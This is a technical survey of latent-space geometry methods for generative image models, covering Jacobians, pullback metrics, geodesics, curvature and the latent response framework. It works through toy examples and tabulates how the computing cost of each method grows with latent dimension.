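# Scalability limits of latent-space analysis tools for high-fidelity generative models

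## Latent spaces and the quantities geometric tools measure

A generative model is a neural network, or a procedure built around one, that produces new images, sounds or other data resembling its training data. Many image generators start from a list of numbers, the latent code, and turn it into a picture. The set of all possible codes is the model's latent space, and the number of coordinates in a code is the latent dimension, d. A small change to the code may rotate a face, darken a background or have no visible effect.

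Researchers can study a generative model by measuring, point by point in its latent space, how strongly the output responds to a change in the latent code, which changes have the most effect, and how curved the set of outputs is. If the code has only two numbers, they can cover the whole space with a grid. Generators of high-quality images have codes of hundreds or many thousands of numbers and far larger networks, so measuring the whole space this way requires too much computation. Researchers therefore need to know how much of this analysis carries over to large models and what can replace the rest.

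### Three families of generator

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network turns an image into a code and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate. During training, the code is sampled as z = μ + σ⊙ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises code distributions that stray far from a standard Gaussian. Because the decoder has to reconstruct each image from codes sampled around that image's mean, neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar images.

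A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which maps random noise to an image, and a second network trained against it to distinguish generated images from real ones (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014, *Generative Adversarial Nets*). The latent space is the space of that input noise. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) gives around 512 as its most common dimension. A GAN has no encoder, so finding the latent code of an existing photograph requires training a separate encoder or searching for a code whose output matches the photograph.

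Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. A fixed process gradually corrupts training images until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse it, refining coarse structure into fine detail (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). The steps must run in sequence, each with its own pass through the network. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) cites a model with 1,000 steps and shows how to sample 10 to 50 times faster by skipping most of them. Later methods train generators that need only a few steps, or one. Unless a model generates in one step, its "decoder" is a chain of network evaluations, and a derivative of the image with respect to the starting noise has to be computed through all of them.

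Many large generators denoise compressed versions of images instead of pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder to compress images into smaller grids of numbers, then trained the diffusion model on those grids. To generate an image, the model denoises a grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, gives the example of a 256×256 colour image compressed to a 64×64×4 grid, which reduces 196,608 numbers to 16,384.

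### Which space is "latent" in a diffusion model

In a VAE or a GAN, one fairly short latent vector determines the whole image, apart from any noise the VAE's decoder adds. StyleGAN, a widely studied family of GANs, first converts its input vector into a second one, and researchers analyze both. In a diffusion model, "latent space" can refer to at least four different spaces.

| Space | Size | Does one point fix the image? |
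|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | Same as the image or grid under denoising | Yes, if later steps add no randomness and the prompt stays the same |
| Noisy state at an intermediate step | Same as the initial noise | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Autoencoder code | Smaller than the image | Yes, through one decoder pass |
| Internal activations of the denoising network | Depends on the network and layer; a new set at every step | In general, no |

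In a diffusion model, the initial noise is the closest equivalent to a GAN's input. But the original sampling method adds fresh noise at every step, so the same initial noise can lead to many images. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) concludes that no single latent space exists in that case. DDIM, the sampler introduced by Song and colleagues, can leave out the added noise, and the initial noise then determines the image.

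It is less clear how orderly this space is. Song and colleagues interpolated between two starting noises and obtained meaningful in-between images. Schaerf found that images near a given starting noise were somewhat similar but then quickly changed to a completely different picture, and that the noise affected only the composition. Part of the difference is probably due to the models, since the prompt in a text-to-image system already determines much of the content. Schaerf also relied on example images and did not measure the rate of change.

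The autoencoder code determines the picture, but Schaerf compares decoding it to decompressing a JPEG file. Most of the generation happens before the code exists, and an arbitrary grid of numbers does not decode to a sensible image.

Researchers became interested in internal activations because edits there are easier to interpret. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Earlier work had found that simple shifts in the bottleneck produce meaningful edits. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) build on this in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studying how the bottleneck responds to changes in the intermediate noisy states. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this kind of shift to add a smile to a face. However,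 the paper notes that the bottleneck activations do not completely specify the image, even when joined across all steps. This is partly because a U-Net has side connections that carry information around the bottleneck.

Schaerf probed this by generating two images in parallel and inserting one image's activations, one layer at a time, into the generation of the other. Some layers controlled structure, others content, and others surface detail and colour. The positions of these layers differed between models. Newer diffusion models often replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no narrow layer like the U-Net's. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes the middle-to-deep self-attention activations as the counterpart.

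### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

The geometric tools need a map from the chosen latent space to the output. Suppose this map, g, is smooth and takes d latent numbers to D output numbers. Its Jacobian J at a code z is the D × d matrix of first derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with latent coordinate j. A small latent step v therefore moves the output by approximately Jv, which has squared length vᵀJᵀJv. The d × d matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric, and it gives the approximate distance the output moves for each small latent step.

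Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) argue for this measure in *Latent Space Oddity*, saying that raw latent distances have no physical units and depend on details of the network. They tested it on VAEs, each trained on images of three handwritten digits. Clustering the codes by ordinary latent distance recovered the digits 0, 1 and 2 with an F-measure of 78%, and using distances from the decoder's geometry raised it to 94%. For 5, 6 and 9, the F-measure rose from 65% to 81%.

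A decoder small enough to work by hand shows what the metric records. Let

g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² − z₂²).

The outputs of the generator g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² − z₂²) form a saddle-shaped surface in three dimensions. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) uses this surface as a test case. The Jacobian J has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2z₁, −2z₂). At the code (1, 0), the last row is (2, 0), so the columns of J are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0). The entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of these columns, so its rows are (5, 0) and (0, 1).

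For a step of 0.1 along each latent coordinate, the metric predicts that the output moves by √5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.224 along z₁ and by 0.1 along z₂. Decoding the new codes directly gives 0.233 and 0.1005. The predictions are slightly off because J describes only the slope at the starting point, and the errors fade as the step shrinks. The step along z₁ therefore moves the output more than twice as far as the equally long step along z₂.

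At (1, 1), the last row of J is (2, −2), and JᵀJ has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). The decoder now stretches small steps most along the diagonal (1, −1), by a factor of 3. Along the other diagonal, (1, 1), the factor is only 1, because z₁² − z₂² stays at zero there. These two directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, and the stretch factors are the singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. A researcher who varied one coordinate at a time would measure a factor of √5 for both and miss the larger stretch along (1, −1).

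All of these quantities depend on how distance between outputs is measured. For images, the default is to compare pixels, but shifting a textured picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance even though no viewer would notice the shift. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) treats it as an open question whether the output space is meaningful for this purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) gives the formula's general form, JᵀGJ, where G encodes another output distance and J must have full column rank, meaning that no latent direction leaves the output unchanged to first order. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, which compares images through the activations of a trained vision network and tracks human judgements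 of similarity better. However, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* points out that a standard classifier's features can change sharply under tiny, meaningless perturbations, which makes a metric built on them sensitive to the same perturbations.

A random decoder maps each code to a distribution of outputs, and the metric has to account for that. For a VAE whose decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, Arvanitidis and colleagues derive an average metric with one term from the Jacobian of the mean and another from the Jacobian of the spread. For diffusion models with random sampling, *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how much the whole distribution of outputs changes as the latent point moves.

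### Curve length, geodesics and curvature

A metric at every point gives a length to every path. For a latent path γ(t) with velocity γ′(t), the length is

L = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t)) dt,

with J evaluated along the path. This is the length of the decoded curve in output space. A geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest under the metric. If the metric were the same everywhere, geodesics would be straight latent lines.

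Geodesics on the saddle can be far from straight in latent space. Shao and colleagues trained a VAE on samples of the surface and looked for a geodesic between the outputs (−3, −3, 0) and (3, −3, 0). If we use the exact formula for g instead of a trained network, the third output falls to −9 at the midpoint of the straight latent line between these points, and the line's decoded length is about 19.5. A path through the origin along the two diagonals keeps the third output at zero and has length 6√2, about 8.5. The geodesic is even shorter because it can round off the corner at the origin.

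In a VAE, geodesics can also keep a path near the training data. The spread term of Arvanitidis and colleagues makes distances long where the decoder's uncertainty is high, so shortest paths go around those regions. But they found that standard VAEs estimate this uncertainty poorly away from the data, so they substituted a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes. Because of this design choice, the paths' avoidance of empty regions is only partly a finding about the model.

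A surface has intrinsic and extrinsic curvature. Intrinsic curvature depends only on distances within the surface, so it can be computed from the metric alone. Extrinsic curvature describes how the surface bends in the space around it. Shao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sheet of paper. Rolling it up bends it in space, but a straight line drawn on the sheet keeps its length and remains a geodesic, so the intrinsic curvature is still zero.

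For a two-dimensional surface in three dimensions, both intrinsic and extrinsic curvature can be calculated from the principal curvatures, which are the strongest and weakest bending at a point. The Gaussian curvature, which is intrinsic, is their product, and the mean curvature, which is extrinsic, is their average. Rolled paper has zero Gaussian curvature and nonzero mean curvature. The centre of the saddle has principal curvatures of 2 and −2, which give a Gaussian curvature of −4 and a mean curvature of zero, so a plot of mean curvature alone would make it look flat.

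A changing metric also does not prove that a surface is curved. For example, a decoder might read its two latent numbers as a radius r and an angle, and output the corresponding point on a flat plane. One entry of its metric is r², so the metric varies from place to place, and straight latent lines are generally not geodesics. Both effects come entirely from the coordinates, because the plane has no curvature of either kind.

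### Products with the Jacobian

Much of this information is available without writing out J. JAX, a numerical computing library, presents the Jacobian both as a matrix and as a linear map that can be applied to a vector. A Jacobian–vector product takes a latent direction v and returns Jv, the first-order change in the output along that direction. Software computes it by carrying the derivative forward through the network alongside the ordinary calculation. A vector–Jacobian product takes a weighting u of the outputs and returns uᵀJ, the sensitivity of that weighted sum to every latent coordinate at once. Software computes it by working backward through the network, using the same backpropagation used to train neural networks.

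In the saddle example at (1, 0), the forward product for the direction v = (1, 0) is Jv = (1, 0, 2). A backward product with u = (0, 0, 1), which weights only the third output, gives uᵀJ = (2, 0). Using Jv as the weighting instead gives (5, 0), which is JᵀJv. Matrix-free methods build on this combination of a forward and a backward product, which multiplies a vector by the pullback metric JᵀJ without storing J or JᵀJ.

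Computing the full Jacobian takes d forward products or D backward ones, as Stanford ASL's *Autodiff with JAX* explains. This is easy with two latent dimensions but becomes harder as models grow. In the experiments of *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026), geodesic computations with pullback metrics did not fit in the available memory.

### What an interpreter hopes to learn

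The most immediate goal is to find the latent directions that change the output strongly, which are those with large eigenvalues of JᵀJ. In the GANs Wang and Ponce studied, some of these directions turned a head or altered an object's size. Another goal is to find where the codes of realistic outputs lie, because most large latent spaces contain regions that training never covered. A VAE's decoder uncertainty can help locate these codes, as can response maps, which show how far a code moves after decoding and re-encoding. Interpreters also look for abrupt changes in the output. A sudden rise in the stretch factors may mark a boundary between kinds of object or a place where the generator is unstable, but the stretch factors alone do not distinguish these cases. A large eigenvalue shows only that the output changes quickly under the chosen distance, so someone has to look at the decoded images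 to find out what changed.

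## Complete grid computations on small autoencoders

Small autoencoders run fast enough for researchers to evaluate them at every point of a fine grid, or to solve for geodesics accurately. The first such studies computed geodesics from the decoder alone. A later method, the latent response framework, also uses the encoder. It maps how latent codes move when the model decodes them and re-encodes the output.

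### Geodesics in early VAEs

At each point of a geodesic, the metric M = JᵀJ, its inverse and its derivatives determine how the path bends. Arvanitidis and colleagues wrote this condition as a system of differential equations and solved it numerically in Matlab. M contains the decoder's first derivatives, so the equations also require its second derivatives. This was manageable because the decoders were small. The decoders for handwritten digits had hidden layers of 32 and 64 units and produced 784 pixels.

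In a VAE trained on the digits 0 and 1, images decoded along a straight latent line switched abruptly from one digit to the other, while images along the geodesic changed more gradually. The researchers also ran random walks through the latent space of a VAE trained on video frames. Walks with ordinary latent steps drifted away from the training codes, but walks scaled by the metric stayed near them much longer because of the metric's uncertainty term. The substitute uncertainty network behind that term has some independent support, since it also raised the mean log-likelihood on held-out digits from −68.25 to −50.34.

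Shao and colleagues avoided second derivatives by representing a path as a chain of latent points z₀, z₁, …, z_T. With the two ends fixed, they adjusted the points in between to minimise

E = (T/2) Σ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖²,

which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring decoded points. The gradient for a point zᵢ depends on g(zᵢ₊₁) − 2g(zᵢ) + g(zᵢ₋₁), a measure of how sharply the decoded path bends there, and multiplying by Jᵀ converts it into a latent direction. To save more time, they replaced Jᵀ with the Jacobian of the encoder, which was faster to compute.

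On the saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line. They then trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces, and on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. For these VAEs, the geodesics were only slightly shorter than the straight lines, and the images along the two paths looked very similar.

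Two further tests by Shao and colleagues supported this result. In the first, they sorted 400 faces into four groups by hair colour and by whether the mouth was open, then calculated what share of the total squared distance lay between groups. The share was 0.778 with geodesic distances and 0.764 with straight-line distances. For groups of house-number digits, the shares were 0.9025 and 0.9021. The second test checked whether the geodesic distances between the faces could all fit into a flat space, which negative eigenvalues in a matrix derived from the distances would rule out. Some eigenvalues were negative, but tiny compared with the positive ones. Shao and colleagues concluded that these generated surfaces have little curvature, but noted that they had tested only one type of network on two datasets.

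The flatness may come partly from the method. Shao and colleagues measured distance from the decoder's output alone, without an uncertainty term. In *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, Hauberg (2018) argued that omitting uncertainty biases the geometry, because a smooth function fitted to data usually behaves very simply where data are missing, which makes paths through those regions too short. Hauberg tested the argument on noisy points from a circle, embedded in 1,000 dimensions and paired with two-dimensional codes, where a correct shortest path would follow the circle. One standard regression method gave paths that detoured through empty regions, where the output hardly changed and measured distances were therefore small. A second method, which extrapolated linearly, gave nearly straight paths. Gaussian process regression, which includes uncertainty, gave paths that followed the circle.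 These were kernel regressions, not neural networks, so the experiment shows a possible cause of the flatness in the face and house-number models but doesn't establish that it was the actual cause.

### Decoding and re-encoding a code

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, proposed the latent response framework. It is built on the response function

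h(z) = f(g(z)),

where g is the decoder and f is the mean output of the encoder. If the two networks were exact inverses, h would return every code unchanged. In a trained VAE, h usually moves the code somewhat, and the framework interprets these movements.

Leeb and colleagues start from the noise in VAE training. Let s = f(x) be the code of an image x, and η the noise added to it. Because the decoder has to reproduce x from s + η, training rewards it for ignoring η. If it succeeds, encoding its output leads back to s. To first order, the result of the round trip is

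h(s + η) ≈ s + J_f (g(s) − x) + J_f J_g η,

where J_f and J_g are the Jacobians of the encoder and the decoder. The term J_f (g(s) − x) is the reconstruction error as it appears in the code, and J_f J_g η is the noise that survives. When both are small, h removes the noise and keeps the part of the code that matters for the image. The same calculation can then be applied to codes that did not come from any image, as long as the encoder can make sense of what the decoder produces from them.

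How much noise survives depends on the data. Suppose the data are single numbers with variance 10, the code is also a single number, and the decoder is linear with output noise of variance 1. The best-fitting decoder is g(z) = 3z, up to sign, and the encoder's mean is f(x) = 0.3x. The response function is therefore h(z) = 0.9z, so 90% of the noise survives. The decoder must respond to small changes in the code because neighbouring codes stand for different data values.

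If the data take only a few separate values, a flexible decoder can produce the same output over a range of codes, and decoding and re-encoding then removes nearly all the noise. Leeb and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the decoder has memorised its training images and can produce nothing else, so every code returns to the code of a training image. Strong contraction can therefore result from gaps in the data or from memorisation, as well as from a well-learned set of images.

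### The response matrix

The response matrix is a d × d table that records how changing one latent coordinate affects each coordinate after the round trip. Its entries are given by

M_jk² = ½ E[(h_k(z′) − h_k(z))²].

To estimate an entry, the researcher draws a code z from a standard Gaussian and makes a copy z′ in which coordinate j has a new random value. The model decodes and re-encodes both codes, and the researcher compares coordinate k of the two results. E is the average over many such draws. The squared difference between two independent standard Gaussian draws averages 2, so the factor ½ makes M_jj equal to 1 when the round trip recovers coordinate j perfectly. In the linear example above, the single entry is 0.9.

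A diagonal entry near zero means that changing the coordinate has no effect the encoder can detect. This is common in VAEs, which often leave some coordinates unused. A large off-diagonal entry means that changing coordinate j also moves coordinate k. Leeb and colleagues expected this for periodic properties, since a model needs two coordinates to arrange values in a circle without a break, and each should respond when the other changes.

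They tested the matrix on 3D-Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images vary in six properties: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*). Every combination of values appears exactly once. The main model was a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty for non-Gaussian codes by β, here 4. It had 24 latent coordinates and about 500,000 parameters.

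Eleven coordinates had diagonal entries between 0.75 and 1.05, and the others were close to zero. Changing coordinate 16 gave a response of 0.18 in coordinate 22, and changing 22 gave a response of 0.16 in 16. Neither had an entry above 0.10 with any other coordinate.

The matrix reveals such a pair without labels, but it cannot show what the pair controls. To find out, Leeb and colleagues used the dataset's labels to build a conditioned matrix. They took the replacement values only from images that differed in one known property, such as floor colour, and measured how strongly each coordinate responded.

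| Property | Coordinates | Response of each coordinate when the other changes | Conditioned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 16 and 22 | 0.16 and 0.18 | 1.04 and 1.06 |
| Wall colour | 15 and 23 | 0.18 and 0.16 | 1.10 and 1.06 |
| Object colour | 2 and 9 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Orientation | 13 and 14 | 0.18 and 0.13 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Shape | 4 and 21 | 0.06 and 0.52 | 1.13 and 0.84 |
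| Scale | 20 | n/a | 0.99 |

For floor colour, no coordinate apart from 16 and 22 had a conditioned response above 0.02. All three colours occupy pairs with similar responses in both directions, as expected for hue, which is circular. But orientation shows the same pattern even though it only ranges from −30 to 30 degrees, so such a pair does not prove that a property is periodic.

Leeb and colleagues also interpreted the matrix as a causal graph. Changing coordinate 20, which controls scale, moved coordinate 4 by 0.17, while changing 4 moved 20 by only 0.03. They concluded that scale influences one of the shape coordinates. However, h includes the encoder, so the same entry would appear if the decoder produced the right shape at a new size and the encoder encoded it as a different shape. The graph's arrows therefore may not reflect what the decoder does to the image.

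They condensed the conditioned matrix into a single score for how well a model separates the known properties. For models with 24 coordinates trained on 3D-Shapes, the score rose from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.78 at β = 8, and three existing scores also rose. The scores disagreed on MPI3D, a dataset showing a robot arm with various objects. One model trained on its simplified version got a perfect 1 on the new score but 0.13 on an established score based on predicting the properties from the code. Heavy penalties had left some MPI3D models with very few active coordinates, which may explain part of the gap.

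### From displacements to curvature

A response map shows where codes move across a two-dimensional grid. At every grid point, the researcher calculates the displacement

u(z) = h(z) − z,

which can be drawn as an arrow from the code to its position after the round trip. Leeb and colleagues interpret the arrow as pointing to the latent manifold, the set of codes that images from the data occupy. The arrow's length then approximates the distance to that set.

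This reading works best when the round trip removes most of the noise. In the linear example, u(z) = −0.1z, so every arrow points to zero, where codes are most common, even though the data occupy the whole line. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), which studies the effect of applying h repeatedly, argues more generally that if an autoencoder contracts locally and approximates the data well enough, its arrows point toward higher code density.

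One way to summarise the arrows is their divergence, which is negative where they converge and positive where they spread apart. The other is the mean curvature,

H = −½ ∇·(u/|u|).

This formula scales every arrow to length one, so only its direction counts, and then takes the divergence. Leeb and colleagues estimated the derivatives by finite differences, comparing values at neighbouring grid points.

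The paper defines u in two ways, and switching between them flips the sign of H everywhere. In the main text, u points from the code to the manifold, but in the appendix that gives the formula for H, it points the opposite way. This section uses the main text's definition, u(z) = h(z) − z, which makes H positive where arrows converge, as in the published maps.

The simplest case is a plane in which every code contracts to the origin. Then h(z) = 0 and u = −z. At distance r from the origin, the scaled arrow is −z/r. The divergence of z/r in a plane is 1/r, so

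H = 1/(2r).

H is 0.5 at a distance of 1 from the origin and 5 at a distance of 0.1. It grows without limit towards the origin, which appears on a map as a sharp spike. The divergence of u itself is −2 everywhere in this example, so it would show that codes converge but not where. On a grid with spacing δ, comparing the neighbours on either side of the origin gives a spike of height 1/δ. Halving the spacing doubles the height, so a spike's position is more informative than its size.

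If codes contract onto a straight line, the scaled arrows are constant on each side and reverse direction across it, which gives a ridge along the line and zero elsewhere. If codes move away from a boundary on both sides, the boundary appears as a negative valley. The arrows can be very short in both ridges and valleys, so their length alone cannot distinguish the manifold from the boundary between two parts of it.

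H describes how the contour lines of distance to the manifold curve in latent space. It differs from the mean curvature of the decoded saddle surface, which describes bending in output space. In the simplest case, the contours are circles of radius r with curvature 1/r, and H is half that value. This interpretation is exact only if each arrow points to the nearest part of the manifold, which training does not guarantee.

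### What the maps found

For the first test, Leeb and colleagues sampled 1,024 points with a little noise from a double helix in three-dimensional space. They trained a VAE with a two-dimensional code, so that one map covered the region of latent space in use. Nearly all the training codes fell where H was positive, and the ridges traced the set of codes. The divergence was slightly negative over most of the map, as expected if the round trip contracts codes almost everywhere.

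They then compared two paths between the same pair of codes. When decoded, the straight line crossed from one spiral to the other and back. A path chosen to stay where H was high followed the learned spiral.

The 3D-Shapes model has too many coordinates to map in full, so Leeb and colleagues mapped the plane of coordinates 16 and 22 and held the other 22 coordinates fixed. The curvature map had ten spikes. They decoded codes across the plane and found that each spike lay in a region with a different floor colour. Burgess and Kim's description of the dataset lists ten floor colours, which matches the number of spikes.

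This is good evidence that the maps can find real structure, because the VAE learned without labels and an independent record of how the images were made confirms the result. In this case, plotting the codes of the training images also reveals ten clusters, but the map also shows the boundaries between them and how far each region extends. Divergence was negative almost everywhere, including far from the clusters, where codes still decoded to proper images. The decoder had thus learned to produce a single floor colour across each wide area of the plane, as a flexible decoder can when the data contain only ten colours.

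The researchers repeated the comparison of paths on the plane of coordinates 13 and 14, which control orientation. Images halfway along the straight line had blurry, unrealistic shadows, but images along the high-curvature path did not. They compared paths between one pair of codes and judged the images by eye. They used the high-curvature path as a substitute for a geodesic, which takes a lot of computation to find, and acknowledge that it may not be the best path along the data manifold.

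Leeb and colleagues trained VAEs with only two latent coordinates on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, so a single map could show the whole representation. Divergence was high along boundaries between clearly different images, such as different digits or thick and thin pen strokes. But they found these maps less intuitive than the ones for 3D-Shapes. Handwriting varies continuously in many ways, and two coordinates have to capture all of that variation, so the lack of neat, separate spikes is not surprising.

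Leeb and colleagues also extended the digit map to four units from the origin in each direction, well beyond most of the training codes. Images near the edges were still recognisable, which they consider a sign of robustness. It also means that a code far from the training data can still produce a sensible-looking image. The displacement u can help identify such codes because it measures how far a code moves.

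### Dependence on one training run

A response map depends on the latent coordinates from a particular training run. Hauberg shows how arbitrary these can be by rotating each code about the origin by an angle that varies with its distance from the origin. Codes with a Gaussian distribution keep that distribution, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images. The new VAE is exactly as good as the old one, but distances in its latent space are different, and a path that was straight in one model could be curved in the other. A response map of the new model could therefore show the same ten floor colours in a twisted arrangement.

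Geodesic distances avoid this problem under certain conditions. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved that two models give the same geodesic distances if they generate the same distribution of data and their decoders produce the same surface. The proof also requires that different codes always decode to different outputs, which Syrota and colleagues note is not guaranteed for VAEs. Response maps instead rely on the decoder's tendency to map many codes to the same image. Leeb and colleagues consider this more realistic, since it is how a decoder filters out noise. Models that better fit the assumptions behind one tool are therefore less suited to the other.

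### Limits of the grid

Leeb and colleagues restricted their maps to planes because a dense grid takes a lot of computation, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A model with 24 coordinates has 276 planes formed by pairs of axes, and the map of each plane can change with the values chosen for the other 22 coordinates. The response matrix narrows the search by showing which pairs are related. With 11 active coordinates, only 55 pairs remain.

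Both tools also follow the coordinate axes, since the matrix changes one coordinate at a time and the maps show planes formed by two axes. They can therefore miss a property that the model encodes along a diagonal. This happened to some extent even in 3D-Shapes, where the information about shape was not fully aligned with the axes and the map did not quite match the positions of the training codes. Leeb and colleagues therefore consider the tools most useful for disentangled models, in which each coordinate controls a separate property. The β-VAE on 3D-Shapes comes close to this.

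They also state that response maps scale poorly to the large representations of high-fidelity generators, and cite NVAE, a VAE with many layers of latent variables, as an example. Their own experiments used small networks and mostly synthetic images. The results show that a grid can recover known structure when a dataset has a few discrete properties and the model represents them separately. The experiments provide no evidence that similar spikes exist in a large model trained on photographs, where pose, lighting and texture vary continuously and there is no complete list of underlying properties to check the map against.

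## How the cost grows with latent dimension and model size

The tools that work on small autoencoders need more computation as the latent dimension d rises, but at very different rates. A grid over the whole latent space is already impossible at d = 24, the latent dimension of the 3D-Shapes model. A response matrix, or the Jacobian at a single code, remains feasible with hundreds of times as many latent coordinates.

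### Counting evaluations and entries

A grid over d latent coordinates with k points per axis has kᵈ points, because each added coordinate multiplies the total by k. With 20 points per axis, two coordinates give 400 points and 24 coordinates give 1.7 × 10³¹. Evaluating a point takes one decoding, plus one encoding for tools that re-encode. At a thousand evaluations per second, the 24-coordinate grid would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

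Restricting the maps to coordinate planes removes the exponential growth. There are d(d−1)/2 such planes, and each needs k² evaluations, so the total grows roughly with the square of d.

The response matrix takes even less computation. For each of N sampled codes, the model processes the original code and d altered copies, for a total of (d+1)N evaluations. N does not have to grow with d. If a coordinate responds linearly, 1,000 samples estimate each entry with a standard error of about 2% for any d.

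The full Jacobian at one code takes d Jacobian–vector products, and the metric JᵀJ then has d² entries. Geodesics and curvature require larger tables. The geodesic equation gives the acceleration of a latent path γ as

γ″ₖ = −Σᵢⱼ Γᵏᵢⱼ γ′ᵢ γ′ⱼ,

where the Christoffel symbols Γᵏᵢⱼ describe how the metric changes from place to place. Swapping i and j makes no difference, so each of the d values of k has d(d+1)/2 distinct symbols, for a total of d²(d+1)/2. The full intrinsic curvature, known as the Riemann curvature tensor, has d²(d²−1)/12 independent components. In two dimensions there is only one, which carries the same information as the Gaussian curvature.

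The table uses k = 20 and N = 1,000. The last column corresponds to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model whose code is a 64×64 grid with four channels. The Jacobian's size assumes a 512×512 colour image and 32-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Formula | d = 2 | d = 24 | d = 512 | d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, evaluations | kᵈ | 400 | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 10⁶⁶⁶ | 10²¹³¹⁶ |
| Coordinate planes | d(d−1)/2 | 1 | 276 | 130,816 | 134 million |
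| Maps of all planes, evaluations | k²d(d−1)/2 | 400 | 110,400 | 52 million | 54 billion |
| Response matrix, evaluations | (d+1)N | 3,000 | 25,000 | 513,000 | 16 million |
| Jacobian at one code, forward products | d | 2 | 24 | 512 | 16,384 |
| Jacobian at one code, memory | 4dD bytes | 6.3 MB | 75 MB | 1.6 GB | 52 GB |
| Metric at one code, entries | d² | 4 | 576 | 262,144 | 268 million |
| Christoffel symbols at one code | d²(d+1)/2 | 6 | 7,200 | 67 million | 2.2 × 10¹² |
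| Curvature components at one code | d²(d²−1)/12 | 1 | 27,600 | 5.7 billion | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ |

At d = 16,384 and a thousand evaluations per second, computing the response matrix takes under five hours and mapping all planes takes about 20 months. If each evaluation takes a second, as it might with a many-step sampler, these times grow to 190 days and 1,700 years. At that slower speed, computing the Jacobian at one code would take under five hours, if a forward product takes as long as an ordinary evaluation.

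The order is different for storage. For a single latent code at d = 16,384, the metric takes up a manageable 1.1 GB, but the Christoffel symbols take up 8.8 TB and the curvature components 24,000 TB.

A geodesic solver can avoid the 8.8 TB table. It only needs the combination of Christoffel symbols that appears in the equation above, and for a pullback metric this gives

γ″ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀa,

where a is the second derivative of the output along the path's current direction. The solver can compute Jᵀa with a few derivative passes and apply the inverse through repeated products with JᵀJ. The chain-of-points method of Shao and colleagues also avoids the table. Each of its iterations decodes the points on the path and runs one backward product per point, however large d is, although a path in a more complicated space may need more iterations.

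These calculations can be slow even in small models. In *Latent Space Non-Linear Statistics*, Kühnel, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) needed about 30 seconds to compute one geodesic with 100 time steps for a model of handwritten digits. They attribute this to the repeated derivatives, the inversion of the metric and the high dimension of the images. They replaced the exact metric with a small network that predicts both the metric and its inverse. The network's output also grows with the latent dimension d, because each of the two matrices has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, or about 134 million at d = 16,384.

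### What coordinate planes leave out

A plane varies two coordinates and holds the others fixed, so even a complete set of planes can miss structure. For example, if a model's response contains the term z₁z₂z₃, maps of the coordinate planes through the origin will all miss it, because at least one of the three coordinates is zero on each plane.

Fixing the third coordinate at 1 instead of 0 would make the term visible in the plane of z₁ and z₂, but it would look like an ordinary two-coordinate interaction. A researcher would have to repeat the map at several values of z₃ to tell the difference. Repeating it for every group of three coordinates takes 2,024 three-dimensional grids at d = 24, or about 16 million evaluations. At d = 16,384, it takes 733 billion grids and 6 × 10¹⁵ evaluations.

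The choice of fixed values matters more as d grows. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Hahm, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that the starting noise of a diffusion model lies close to a sphere. With 16,384 Gaussian coordinates, the distance from the origin is nearly always within two or three units of 128. A plane through the origin that extends three units along each axis stays within 4.3 units of the origin, so it contains no typical starting noise. Fixing the other 16,382 coordinates at values drawn from a Gaussian solves this, but then the two remaining coordinates are only a tiny part of the code.

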